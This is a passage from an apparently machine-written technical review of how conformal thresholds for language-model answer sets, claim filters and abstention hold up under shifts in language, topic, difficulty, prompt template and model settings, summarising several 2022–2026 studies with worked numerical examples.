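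In a sample of 1,000 requests per language, Yao and colleagues looked at those for which the model's first choice was correct both in English and in another language. gpt-6-luna gave that choice a probability of at least 0.9 more often in English, by 11.2 percentage points on average, and the gaps were similar for models from Microsoft and Perplexity. When the researchers machine-translated the requests into English first, the gap for gpt-6-luna shrank to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The English requests were the originals in this dataset, which might have favoured them. But the gap was at least 25 points for all three models on requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written and people had then translated into English.

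When a model assigns lower probabilities to correct answers, its answer rate falls before its coverage does. At a cut-off of 0.9, gpt-6-luna answered 59% of English requests and 32% of Khmer ones, a difference of 27 points, while coverage under the pooled threshold differed by nine points. An answer set can keep a correct option whose probability is far below 0.9, so it loses coverage only when that probability becomes very small.

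### Why calibration error is a poor substitute

Across languages, researchers have measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, more often than coverage. Mariya reports that *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) found clear miscalibration in languages with few digital resources and in languages structurally distant from English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found worse calibration outside English across several model families.

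Such a difference could plausibly reduce coverage. If the model is overconfident in Swahili, it puts most of its probability on wrong options more often than in English. In those cases the correct option gets little probability, so its score rises and a threshold set on English data excludes it. This is an inference, and it depends on the model being overconfident. An underconfident model spreads its probability too evenly, so the correct option may still fall within the threshold.

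Differences in calibration error between languages also don't reliably predict differences in coverage. Mariya measured calibration errors of 39% in English and 49% in Arabic for Qwen's original probabilities, yet coverage was 90% in both because each language had its own threshold. For gpt-6-luna, the calibration error in each of the 50 other languages was within 1.8 points of the English figure, but the pooled threshold covered 93% of requests in English and 84% in Khmer.

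## Does claim filtering stay reliable on new topics and other models' text?

More parts can change in a claim filter than in a multiple-choice system: the model that writes the response, the model that splits it into claims, the scorer and the source of the labels. A threshold is valid only for the combination of parts that produced the calibration data. Researchers have tested filters on responses from other models, prompts of different difficulty and other types of problem, but most of these tests changed several things at once.

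### Calibrating on GPT-4's responses

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, ran the broadest of these tests. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives a reference text with the question. They supplied the reference text directly so that search failures would not affect the results.

| Data set | Task | Reference text |
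|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One-paragraph biographies of 601 people | The person's Wikipedia page |
| MATH-1K | 1,050 competition mathematics problems | General background knowledge written by gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model |
| NQ-1K | 1,000 questions typed into a search engine | The long answer supplied with the benchmark |

The study compared four ways of scoring a claim. For the model confidence score, a language model rates the claim from 0 to 1. The other three use a small classifier that judges whether the reference text supports the claim. Document entailment compares the claim with the whole text. Average entailment compares it with each sentence and averages the results, leaving out neutral sentences. Conservative entailment accepts a claim only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it.

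Chen and colleagues then set the threshold separately on two calibration sets. The matching set held 50 prompts from the same data, answered by the same model whose responses they would filter. The mismatched set held 50 items from the GPT-4 output that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand. The table summarises how the filters performed with the GPT-4 threshold. The paper gives the sizes of the drops only in plots.

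| Model that writes and scores | Empirical factuality with the GPT-4 threshold |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Below target for some scorers, especially at high targets, with a large drop in mathematics |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Often below target on all three data sets |
| SmolLM2-360M | Below target, most clearly in mathematics and on search questions |

With Qwen3-4B, some of the entailment scorers stayed at or above the target, but they did so by deleting many true claims, keeping so little that false claims had few chances to get through. The same scorers did worse with Llama-3.2-3B, so a developer can't expect one scorer to stay reliable when the model changes.

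### What differed between the two calibration sets

This experiment provides little evidence about new topics. Mohri and Hashimoto took their prompts from the same three sources, and Chen and colleagues conclude that switching the model "for the same dataset" can break exchangeability. This suggests that they paired each data set with GPT-4 output on the same kind of prompt, so the topic stayed roughly the same while the model that wrote the text changed.

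The experiments differed in more than which model wrote the text. GPT-4 answered from memory, whereas the newer models had a reference text. The labelling rules also differed. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and counted subjective statements as true. In the new experiments, gpt-5-nano accepted a claim if the reference text supported it or, where the benchmark had an official answer, if the claim matched that answer. A threshold based on the more lenient labels can let through claims that the stricter labeller marks as false.

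This may explain part of the drop in mathematics. The background text for a problem states general theorems and formulas, not its intermediate results. A correct step such as "x = 47" might therefore count as unsupported, although Mohri and Hashimoto would have labelled it true.

Chen and colleagues compared gpt-5-nano's labels with those of two graduate students on 200 biography claims. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, about as often as the students agreed with each other (73.0%). Any two labellers therefore disagreed on about a quarter of the claims, and the check did not include mathematics. Small labelling errors add up because a single rejected claim makes the whole response count as false. If a labeller wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will reject about 23% of responses that contain five true claims.

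The calibration sets were also small. With 50 responses and a 90% target, random sampling of the calibration set alone gives true factuality a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Testing on more prompts or models doesn't reduce this variation, because every result for a data set reuses the same GPT-4 calibration items. A shortfall of a few points on one data set is therefore weak evidence of unreliability. The large drop in mathematics and the failures across all three data sets are harder to attribute to chance, but they don't show how much of the loss came from the model that wrote the text and how much from the labels.

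### When a factual response is empty

A filter can meet its factuality target and still be useless, because an empty response counts as true. In an extreme case from *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), standard filtering of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions reached exactly 90% factuality but kept only 2% of the claims. The responses averaged about 17 claims, so if all had been that long, at most about a third could have kept any.

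Chen and colleagues propose four measures that make this visible.

- The non-empty rate is the share of responses that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of non-empty responses in which every claim is true.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of responses with enough correct information to infer the answer to the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness counts only the questions for which the response was sufficient before filtering.

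The second follows from the first and ordinary factuality, much as the error among answered questions follows from the answer rate:

factuality among non-empty responses = 1 − (1 − empirical factuality) / non-empty rate

The next table applies it to a filter with an empirical factuality of 90%.

| Non-empty rate | Factuality among non-empty responses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
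| 10% | 0% |

In the medical example, if one third of responses were non-empty after filtering, about three in ten of the responses users received would contain a false claim.

Even when filtering leaves some claims and all of them are true, the response may not answer the question. For example, the filtered text about swimmer's ear would not answer a question about diabetes. Claims also depend on one another, so filtering often leaves a response incomplete or unhelpful (*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, 2026).

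Sufficient correctness detects these failures, but it combines the filter's mistakes with those of the writing model. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are sufficient before filtering and 40 afterwards. Sufficient correctness is then 40%. The conditional measure counts only the 80 responses that were sufficient before filtering, so it is 40/80, or 50%, which means the filter made half of them insufficient.

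The conditional measure can't be lower than the plain one, because both have the same numerator and the conditional one never has a larger denominator. Chen and colleagues report this ordering as a finding, and in one comparison they take it as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. The useful figure is how far the conditional measure falls below 100%. They used gpt-5-nano to judge sufficiency, and the check against human labels covered only whether claims were true.

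A larger scorer did not reliably keep more useful content. At a 95% target, Qwen3-0.6B performed as well as Qwen3-32B by these measures on all three data sets. Giving the scorer the reference text helped more consistently than using a larger scorer.

### Inserting plausible false claims

A new topic may lead a model to make more false claims, or more convincing ones. Chen and colleagues simulated this by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test response with false ones and keeping the old threshold. They had gpt-5-nano write each replacement, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". It then judged whether a language model might plausibly make that mistake and, if not, wrote another.

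Empirical factuality fell sharply as the rate increased, for all three models and on all three data sets. In mathematics it dropped quickly even at 10%, probably because a changed number can make a step wrong without making it look unusual. Setting a very high target raised factuality again but also removed many true claims.

This drop is steep because every remaining claim must be true. Suppose a response has 20 true claims and a filter catches each inserted false claim independently with a probability of 95%. If 10% of the claims are replaced with false ones, the filter must catch two, and the chance that it catches both is 0.95², or 90%. The chance of catching every false claim falls to 77% when 25% are replaced and 60% when 50% are. If factuality was 90% before the insertions, it falls to about 81%, 70% and 54% at the three rates.

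These tests are harsher than most changes of topic because the procedure selects false claims for their plausibility. They are more like a change to a topic where misconceptions are widespread or where the model repeats the same error.

Chen and colleagues also tried to prepare the filter by inserting false claims into the calibration set at rates of 10%, 25% and 50%, while keeping the rate in the test responses at 25%. With 10% in calibration, factuality remained below the target. With 25%, it returned to the target, as the theory predicts, because both sets then came from the same process. With 50%, the filter was stricter than necessary.

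Restoring the guarantee produced many more empty responses, most of all in mathematics. The scorers could not separate the inserted false claims from true ones, so the higher threshold removed both. The test conditions were also favourable, because the same model wrote the false claims for both calibration and testing. A developer would have to guess how often errors will occur and what they will look like.

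It is unclear which scorer works best under these conditions. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* found that confidence scores based on the reference text were generally the most robust and kept the most true claims. When the researchers inserted false claims, entailment scores let the fewest through. Chen and colleagues found that document entailment matched or beat model confidence on biographies, but model confidence kept more true claims in mathematics.

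### Harder questions in medicine

Noh and colleagues tested a change in difficulty while keeping the field, the model that wrote the responses and the labelling method the same. They took medical questions from Cherian and colleagues' collection, ranked the responses by how well they agreed with resampled responses, and put the more reliable ones in the calibration set and the more error-prone ones in the test set.

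The filter combines ratings from three large open-weight models and sets a separate threshold for each of three risk groups, which depend on wording. Long responses, numbers and words such as "always" or "cure" raise the risk score, while phrases such as "research shows" lower it. The table compares empirical factuality under this shift with empirical factuality when calibration and test questions had the same mix.

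| Risk group | 80% target: same mix | 80% target: harder questions | 90% target: same mix | 90% target: harder questions | 95% target: same mix | 95% target: harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 68% | 89% | 85% | 95% | 94% |
| Medium | 79% | 65% | 91% | 82% | 95% | 87% |
| High | 80% | 77% | 89% | 88% | 95% | 92% |

All nine results for harder questions are below their targets, by 1 to 15 points. In the other experiments, Noh and colleagues used 1,500 responses for calibration and 500 for testing. If they did so here and the groups were equal in size, each result at the 80% target would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points from chance alone. The gaps in the low-risk and medium-risk groups are too large to be explained by that much variation, but most of the smaller gaps could be noise.

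Questions became harder within each group, so the groups did not protect against the shift. The filter did not clearly delete more claims, either. At the 80% target it kept between 62% and 83% of claims, depending on the group, compared with 71% overall when the mix was the same. Noh and colleagues also test a correction based on density ratios, the approach that *CoFact* uses for prompts that keep changing over time.

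The medical labels have the weakness already noted for Cherian and colleagues' data. Noh and colleagues' most carefully labelled data come from ExpertQA, for which 484 experts in 32 fields wrote questions and checked the responses. On these data, standard filtering had a factuality of 91% whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%, so it missed the 95% target even without any deliberate shift. This is probably because some false claims had the highest possible score. This version of the filter keeps claims that score exactly at the threshold, so no threshold could remove these false claims.

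There appears to be no published test of a claim filter calibrated in another field and then applied to legal questions. Noh and colleagues name law as a field where false claims are harmful, but they report ExpertQA results for only three groups: biology and medicine, technology and science, and all other fields combined.

### From arithmetic to word problems

The clearest test on a new type of problem uses reasoning steps instead of separate facts. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) keep every step of a worked solution up to the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold, and discard the rest. The guarantee limits how often the kept part contains an error.

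The scorer was trained and the threshold set on one data set, then both were applied to another. With a 5% limit on the error rate, moving from arithmetic expressions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, raised the error rate to 14.8%. Moving in the opposite direction gave an error rate of 5.1%.

The second result is only weak evidence of successful transfer, because the error rate could hardly have been much higher. In a separate experiment with a 10% limit, the filter kept every arithmetic step, and 8.3% of the arithmetic solutions contained an error. Even without a filter, the rate would therefore have been only about three points above the 5% limit.

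The first direction may have failed because the threshold for arithmetic is too high for word problems. In Cheung and colleagues' examples, the threshold is 0.995 for arithmetic and 0.156 for word problems. One word problem asks what share of a collection is water cards after its owner loses some cards and buys others. The solution doesn't subtract the lost cards from the total, and this wrong step has a score of 0.473. Filtering at 0.156 removes the step, but filtering at 0.995 would keep it. The comparison is approximate because each data set had its own scorer, and a scorer trained on arithmetic would have given the step a different score.

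As with answer sets, the loss was larger when the threshold came from the easier material. The experiment does not separate the effect of the old threshold from that of the old scorer, and a developer who reuses a whole system would face both.

### When the labels do not match expert judgement

All these results measure factuality by labels that the researchers chose. A filter can meet its guarantee on a new topic when an automatic labeller judges the claims, yet miss it when a specialist judges them. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem for answer sets, which depend on labels in the same way.

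Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared 14 automatic measures with radiologists' judgements of generated X-ray reports, ten for each of 97 studies. The radiologists looked at the images and accepted a report if every finding they considered clinically relevant was correct. CheXbert, the labelling model that Quach and colleagues had used, showed no positive correlation with these judgements (−0.13, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.09). The best measure, GREEN, which counts clinically significant errors, had a correlation of 0.70.

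The reference reports that CheXbert uses for comparison were part of the problem. The radiologists rejected 30 of the 97 original reports written by doctors, so a generated report could lose marks for mentioning a finding that the doctor had missed. A claim filter calibrated against a reference text can also penalize a correct claim because the reference omits it.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues then calibrated answer sets with CheXbert's labels and tested them against the radiologists' judgements. When a report needed a CheXbert score of at least 0.4 to count as acceptable, a method called SCOPE-Gen reached 53% to 54% coverage against a target of 55%. When they raised this cut-off to 0.6, coverage rose to 70% or 71%, and the sets grew from about two reports to between five and six. The close match at 0.4 therefore depended on the choice of cut-off, which a developer could not have checked without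 radiologists' labels.

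## Do abstention thresholds hold when questions are harder or come from another dataset?

When prompts change, a system that can abstain may have a higher error rate on the questions it answers than the limit its threshold was meant to guarantee. Salem and colleagues measured how often this happens with three open-weight models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

Most of their experiments use ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from school exams. A question's uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives its chosen option. In each of 500 trials, they split the questions at random into a calibration half and a test half. They tried 100 thresholds and kept the loosest one whose 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate was at most 10%. With a valid procedure and no shift, the true error rate should exceed 10% for at most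 5% of calibration sets.

### More hard questions

Salem and colleagues divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds. They calibrated on equal shares of each and tested on a harder mix of 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy questions.

| Model | Same mix: error among answered | Same mix: trials above 10% | Harder mix: error among answered | Harder mix: trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
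| Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 11% | 9.9% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 9% | 8.6% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.4% | 9% | 5.1% | 15% |

The 47% for Qwen is the share of trials above the limit and does not measure how far they exceeded it. Qwen's average error with the harder mix was still just under 10%, so close to the limit that ordinary variation puts about half of the trials above it.

Invented figures close to Qwen's results show how the mix of questions alone can do this. Suppose the system answers every easy and medium question and half of the hard ones, and that 1% of its easy answers, 6% of its medium answers and 21% of its hard answers are wrong. If the three groups are the same size, it answers 83% of all questions and gets 7.0% of those wrong. If half of the questions are hard, it answers 75% and gets 9.9% of those wrong, although its error rate within each group stays the same.

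### Hard for which model?

In this experiment, a question counted as hard if the model's own uncertainty score for it was in the top third. The test is therefore partly circular, because adding hard questions means adding questions with high scores, and the threshold acts on those same scores. It also leaves out an important kind of hard question, one that the model answers confidently but wrongly.

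Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test, using another model's scores on the same questions to define difficulty. A single threshold then exceeded the limit in 31% of trials for Qwen, 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma. The circular definition had overstated how often this happened for Qwen and greatly understated it for Gemma.

Gemma's result probably reflects its low answer rate and the difference between the two definitions of difficulty. Without a shift, its threshold let it answer only 29% of questions, less than the easy third, so under the first definition it declined nearly all hard questions, however many there were. Under the second, some of the added questions are hard for Qwen, but Gemma answers them confidently. Neither definition uses human judgements of difficulty, and the same questions may be hard for two models trained on similar text.

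A more extreme test calibrates the threshold on easy questions only and applies it to hard ones, or the reverse. When difficulty was defined by the model's own scores, the system answered no questions in either direction. For thresholds calibrated on easy questions, this result follows from the definition, because every hard question has a higher score than every easy one.

When Salem and colleagues calibrated the system on hard questions, it answered no questions, easy or hard. This suggests that no threshold passed on the hard questions. They instead attribute the unanswered easy questions to an overly strict threshold, but any threshold that admits even one hard question also admits every easy one. When they calibrated on easy questions, the system answered all the easy ones with an error rate of 0.8%.

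When difficulty was defined by another model, a threshold calibrated on easy questions let Qwen answer some of the hard ones, and 23.3% of those answers were wrong, more than twice the limit. This result is more informative because the definition of difficulty no longer guarantees that the threshold will screen out the hard questions.

### Why trials without a shift also exceeded the limit

Even with the same mix of questions, 9% to 11% of trials were above the limit, about twice the 5% allowance. Noise in the test sample and the search over 100 thresholds are more plausible causes than the one Salem and colleagues give. They say the small calibration set of about 586 questions makes the Clopper–Pearson bound loose. That can't explain the excess, because the bound is valid at any sample size and a loose bound would make violations rarer.

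The guarantee limits the true error rate, but Salem and colleagues counted a violation whenever the observed error in the test half exceeded 10%. The two halves also come from the same 1,172 questions, so a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves more errors in the test half.

Suppose Qwen answers 996 of the questions at some threshold and gets 88 of them wrong, an error rate of 8.8%. If each half contains 498 of these answers, the threshold passes when the calibration half has at most 38 errors. This happens in about 11% of random splits, and the test half then has at least 50 errors, or just over 10%. A single threshold that meets the limit on all the questions can therefore appear to violate it in about 11% of trials.

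Searching over thresholds also adds risk, because each extra threshold is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. This risk grows much more slowly than the number of thresholds, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their answered questions and so are far from independent tests. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), which calibrates when a model may stop computing early, reports that nearby thresholds tend to perform similarly.

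Suppose the true error rate is just above 10% at every threshold, so no threshold should pass. With 50 labelled questions, a threshold can pass with 29 answers and no errors or with 46 answers and one error. The first outcome has a probability of 4.7%, and checking for both raises the total probability of passing a bad threshold to 7.2%. With 100 labelled questions, there are five such chances to pass, and the total is 11.5%. The increase is usually smaller in practice, because error rates tend to fall as the threshold tightens, so fewer thresholds have error rates close to the limit.

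In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that this kind of search can fail even without noise from a test sample. They study a related rule that also picks the loosest threshold that passes, but uses no confidence bound. For one artificial distribution and 25 calibration cases, they calculate a true average error of 20.8% against a limit of 20%, so the rule does not always keep the average error within its limit.

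A stricter confidence level reduces the problem. When Salem and colleagues cut the allowed failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, violations for Qwen fell from 11.0% to 5.4%, while the answer rate fell by only about two percentage points. A full correction for 100 thresholds would divide the 5% by 100, which would lower the number of errors allowed among 498 answers from 38 to 28.

These problems make the 47% an unreliable estimate of how often the true error rate exceeded 10%, but they do not explain the jump from 11% to 47%, because Salem and colleagues chose thresholds and counted violations the same way for both mixes.

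### Separate thresholds for each difficulty group

They propose calibrating a separate threshold for each difficulty group. If the error among answers is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% for any mix of the groups. In the test with more hard questions, the error with separate thresholds exceeded the limit in no trials for Qwen and Llama and in 11% of trials for Gemma. When difficulty was defined by another model, the figures were 2% for Qwen, 2% for Llama and 7% for Gemma. A developer using that second definition in a real service would have to run the other model on every question to know its group.

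Their full method adds a general threshold as a fallback.

1. Calibrate a threshold for each group. The allowed failure rate of 5% is divided by the total number of thresholds, so that all of them should hold together.
2. Set aside the calibration questions that these thresholds would answer, and calibrate the general threshold on the rest.
3. For a new question, try its group's threshold and then the general one. Decline the question if its uncertainty is above both.

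The second step is necessary because the general threshold applies only to questions that the group thresholds have rejected, which are harder than average. The next table compares the full method with a single threshold when the mix of questions stays the same.

| Model | Single threshold: answer rate | Full method: answer rate | Single threshold: error among answered | Full method: error among answered | Full method: trials above 10% |
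|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 3% |

Qwen's answer rate falls by 37 percentage points. About 11 of these come from dividing the 5% among the thresholds, and the rest come from the grouping and the fallback rule. The error rate is 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%, so the system declines many questions that it could have answered within the limit.

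Most of the group method's protection comes from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared it with a single threshold strict enough to give the same answer rate, and recorded how often the worst difficulty group exceeded 10%. With the harder mix, this happened in 1.0% of trials for Qwen and 1.4% for Llama under both methods. For Gemma, it happened in 5.4% of trials with the group method and 8.6% with the strict threshold. With the ordinary single threshold, which answers many more questions, it happened in 70% to 96% of trials.

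The results match closely partly because each group is a range of the same score that the thresholds use. Answering all easy questions, some medium ones and no hard ones is therefore the same as applying a single, stricter threshold. The group method still has a practical advantage because it finds a cautious answer rate from the calibration data, while the single threshold in this comparison copied its answer rate from the group method.

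Separate thresholds could help more when groups are based on subject or language, since a model can be equally confident in two subjects but much less accurate in one. This study provides little evidence on that, partly because its version of ARC has no subject labels. MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, does have them, but under the full method Llama answered only 2.7% of its questions and the other two models answered almost none.

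### From a harder exam to an easier one

When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama on MMLU-Pro and tested it on ARC, it answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% when they calibrated on ARC itself. The rate was low because MMLU-Pro is hard, which made the threshold strict. A single threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro let Llama answer only 9.1% of MMLU-Pro questions, so its answer rate roughly tripled on ARC rather than falling because the questions were unfamiliar.

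Salem and colleagues give only answer rates for this test, but the error rate was probably low. Under the group method, Llama answered 47.5% of ARC questions with an error rate of 2.0%. The old threshold let it answer only 28.8%, so the error rate should be even lower. But the old threshold also withholds answers to about four in ten of the questions that Llama could have answered under the group method.

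Qwen and Gemma answered no ARC questions after calibration on MMLU-Pro because no threshold passed for either model, even on MMLU-Pro itself. Both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong. Salem and colleagues suggest instead that the scores of these two models shift more between the exams.

The same problem affects their test on open questions. When they calibrated on NQ Open, a set of questions typed into Google, and tested on TriviaQA, the answer rate was zero. It was also zero when they calibrated only on 500 labelled TriviaQA questions, so the change of dataset can't be the cause, although they conclude that the two datasets are incompatible.

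Other results suggest that small models can rarely meet a strict error limit on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues calibrated on TriviaQA's own labels and allowed an error rate of 20%, twice the limit used by Salem and colleagues. Under the best of their certified rules, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 0.4% of questions and Qwen3-8B only 5.8%. With an uncertified search, the models answered 35% and 37%, with error rates close to 20%, so part of the loss comes from how conservative the certified rules are. The rule for marking answers probably matters too. Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer sufficiently similar to the reference, and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 94% of TriviaQA questions at a 10% limit.

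### From familiar tasks to harder ones

Moving to a harder dataset is more dangerous, because the old threshold may be too loose. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHIFT-JEV* with a sounder search, trying thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to loose, on data they had not used to propose them. They calibrated two Qwen3 models on news topics, film reviews, yes/no questions, ARC and two other tasks, with a 10% limit at 90% confidence.

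On MMLU, the 4-billion-parameter version answered 66.5% of questions and got 16.0% of those wrong. Its error rate was above the limit in all 50 simulated streams of questions. The 0.6-billion-parameter version answered only 18.2% of questions, but 27.3% of its answers were wrong. A threshold search that is valid on the old data therefore doesn't protect a system on new data.

With the same thresholds, the models abstained on every item in two other new tasks, sorting bank customers' requests and sorting financial news. This was sensible at least for the smaller model, which was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of decisions it was most confident in. The models made more high-confidence errors on MMLU than on these two tasks.

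How often a threshold fails also depends on the uncertainty score. Over nine changed test sets and three training runs, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests when the score was its highest option probability. A learned score, which also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options, reduced this to 5. The larger model exceeded the limit in 5 tests with the first score and 3 with the learned one. The runs share test questions, so the 27 tests are not independent. Salem and colleagues found little difference between most scores on ARC, but they compared them without a shift. Their questions also all had the same number of options, which leaves less for a learned score to correct.

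Larger and more recent models have the same problem with images. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures, sets a threshold at a 5% error rate on some datasets and applies it to others. Averaged across multiple-choice tasks, five models were wrong on 5.4% to 5.8% of the questions they answered in the milder of two test set-ups, and on 6.0% to 10.9% in the harder one. In the milder set-up, error was below 2% on charts and on text in images, but 10% to 12% on knowledge questions and general questions about pictures.

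Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, reports that a fixed threshold missed its error target on 14 of 16 transfers between datasets for tasks with structured output, such as extracting names from a text.

Thresholds can also transfer reasonably well between datasets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies a system that makes doubtful statements vaguer. It set the thresholds on LongFact and tested them on FactScore, both collections of long factual answers. The error rate stayed broadly near its target, especially when the target was low, though the trade-off was worse than on LongFact. However, these two datasets are more alike than a school exam and a set of bank requests. The results are also averages across models, so individual models may have done worse.

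### How many new labels a threshold needs

A developer who can label some of the new questions can calibrate on them. Salem and colleagues measured how many labels this takes for Llama on ARC, using either ARC labels alone or ARC labels added to the MMLU-Pro calibration set.

| Labelled ARC questions | Answer rate, ARC labels alone | Answer rate, ARC and MMLU-Pro labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
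| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 25 labels, no threshold can pass, because a 10% limit requires at least 29 answers even if all are correct. With 50 labels, a passing threshold must let the model answer at least 58% of the calibration questions. The average answer rate of 27.7% implies that the search found a passing threshold in only about half of the trials. A developer who labels 50 questions can expect either a fairly useful system or one that answers nothing.

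These minimums apply only to the questions the system answers, so a developer needs more labels when the system answers less often. To certify a threshold that admits 30% of questions, a developer needs about 97 labels if none of the answers is wrong. If about 5% of the answers are wrong, the developer needs roughly 340 labels to get the required 103 answered questions.

Adding the old MMLU-Pro labels helps when ARC labels are very scarce, but from 100 ARC labels onward it reduces the answer rate. The model gets so many MMLU-Pro questions wrong that they keep the threshold strict. Calibrating on the mixed set also gives no guarantee for ARC. It was probably safe here because the MMLU-Pro questions were harder. Easier old questions would make the threshold too loose.

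Wrong labels can do as much harm as missing ones. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the calibration labels on ARC, Qwen's answer rate fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 8.5%. Most of Qwen's confident answers are correct, so a random flip usually marks a right answer as wrong and makes the threshold stricter. A marking scheme that is too lenient loosens the threshold, so the system answers questions it should decline.

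Even a few hundred labels do not guarantee a useful threshold. Saeed and colleagues trained their models further on each new task, then calibrated on 160 labelled questions per task. On everyday user requests, half of which matched none of the listed options, the larger model answered 67% with an error rate of 3.5%. It answered about 22 of 300 questions on financial news and got six wrong, and it still answered none of the bank customers' requests.

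## Do set size and abstention rise when errors rise?

A developer without labels for new prompts can still track set size and the abstention rate. The invented example with four kinds of change showed that both can stay the same, or even seem to improve, while errors increase. Several experiments with real models measured these signals alongside errors. In the most direct one, more abstention usually came with fewer errors.

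### A new template for the same questions

Salem and colleagues used a standard few-shot prompt on ARC to set a threshold for each of three models, with a limit of 10% errors among answered questions. They then kept the thresholds and changed the template, either asking the model to reason step by step or using formal academic language. Recalibrating on the new template brought the error rate to between 6.7% and 7.8%, and the last column shows the abstention rate after recalibration.

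| Model | Template | Abstention rate, old threshold | Error among answered, old threshold | Abstention rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 13.1% | 7.3% | – |
| | Reasoning | 32.6% | 20.3% | 64.0% |
| | Formal | 10.0% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 27.1% | 7.7% | – |
| | Reasoning | 47.5% | 4.3% | 36.0% |
| | Formal | 18.8% | 9.9% | 24.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Standard | 47.9% | 7.3% | – |
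| | Reasoning | 64.6% | 4.8% | 54.0% |
| | Formal | 49.6% | 6.2% | 40.1% |

The reasoning template raised abstention by 17 to 20 percentage points in all three models, but the error rate nearly tripled for Qwen and fell by more than a third for Llama and Gemma. A developer who saw only the abstention rates could not have told which model's errors had risen.

In five of the six changes, abstention and error moved in opposite directions, although some of the differences are small enough to be noise. This is the expected result if a template mainly raises or lowers all uncertainty scores. Raising the scores under a fixed threshold has the same effect as making the threshold stricter, so the system answers fewer questions and usually gets fewer of them wrong. Abstention and error rise together only if the model also becomes less accurate on the questions it still answers.

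Qwen abstained more and also gave more wrong answers. Multiplying its answer rate by its error rate shows that it answered 13.7% of all questions wrongly, up from 6.3%, while the share it answered correctly fell from 81% to 54%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to reasoning, which they say spreads the model's probability more widely and so raises the scores even of correct answers. That can explain the extra abstention but not the extra errors. If the answers had not changed and only their scores had risen, fewer wrong answers would have stayed under the old threshold. More than twice as many did, so Qwen must also have become confidently wrong more often.

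The rise in abstention was therefore a useful signal for Qwen, but it was too small to keep errors within the limit. The old threshold produced an abstention rate of 32.6%, while meeting the limit again required 64.0%. Llama and Gemma abstained more than necessary under the old threshold, and recalibration raised the share of questions they answered by about 11 percentage points.

Llama's result with the formal template is the most misleading. It declined fewer questions, which looks like an improvement, but its average error rate rose from 7.7% to 9.9%, just within the limit.

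### Sets that shrink as they lose correct answers

Coverage can also fall when the prompts stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature, which controls how sharply the model concentrates its probability, and the quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. They tested eight models of up to 7 billion parameters in 12 settings, combining three number formats with four temperatures.

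On MMLU-Pro, thresholds calibrated and used at the same setting had an average coverage of 90.2%. Thresholds calibrated at the other 11 settings had an average coverage of 63.9% when the models ran with four-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5.

Comparing set sizes before and after the change under the same threshold shows what a monitor would have recorded, whereas comparing the old and new thresholds on the new outputs shows how much larger the sets should be. When calibration and use matched, the sets averaged 7.1 options, both across the four temperatures with four-bit weights and across the three number formats at a temperature of 0.5. This agreement makes 7.1 a good estimate of what a developer would see at calibration. After the change, the sets averaged 4.0 options, a drop of more than 40%, while coverage fell by 26 percentage points.

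The same pattern was milder on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Sets shrank from about 2.0 options to 1.4, and coverage fell from 91% to 83%.

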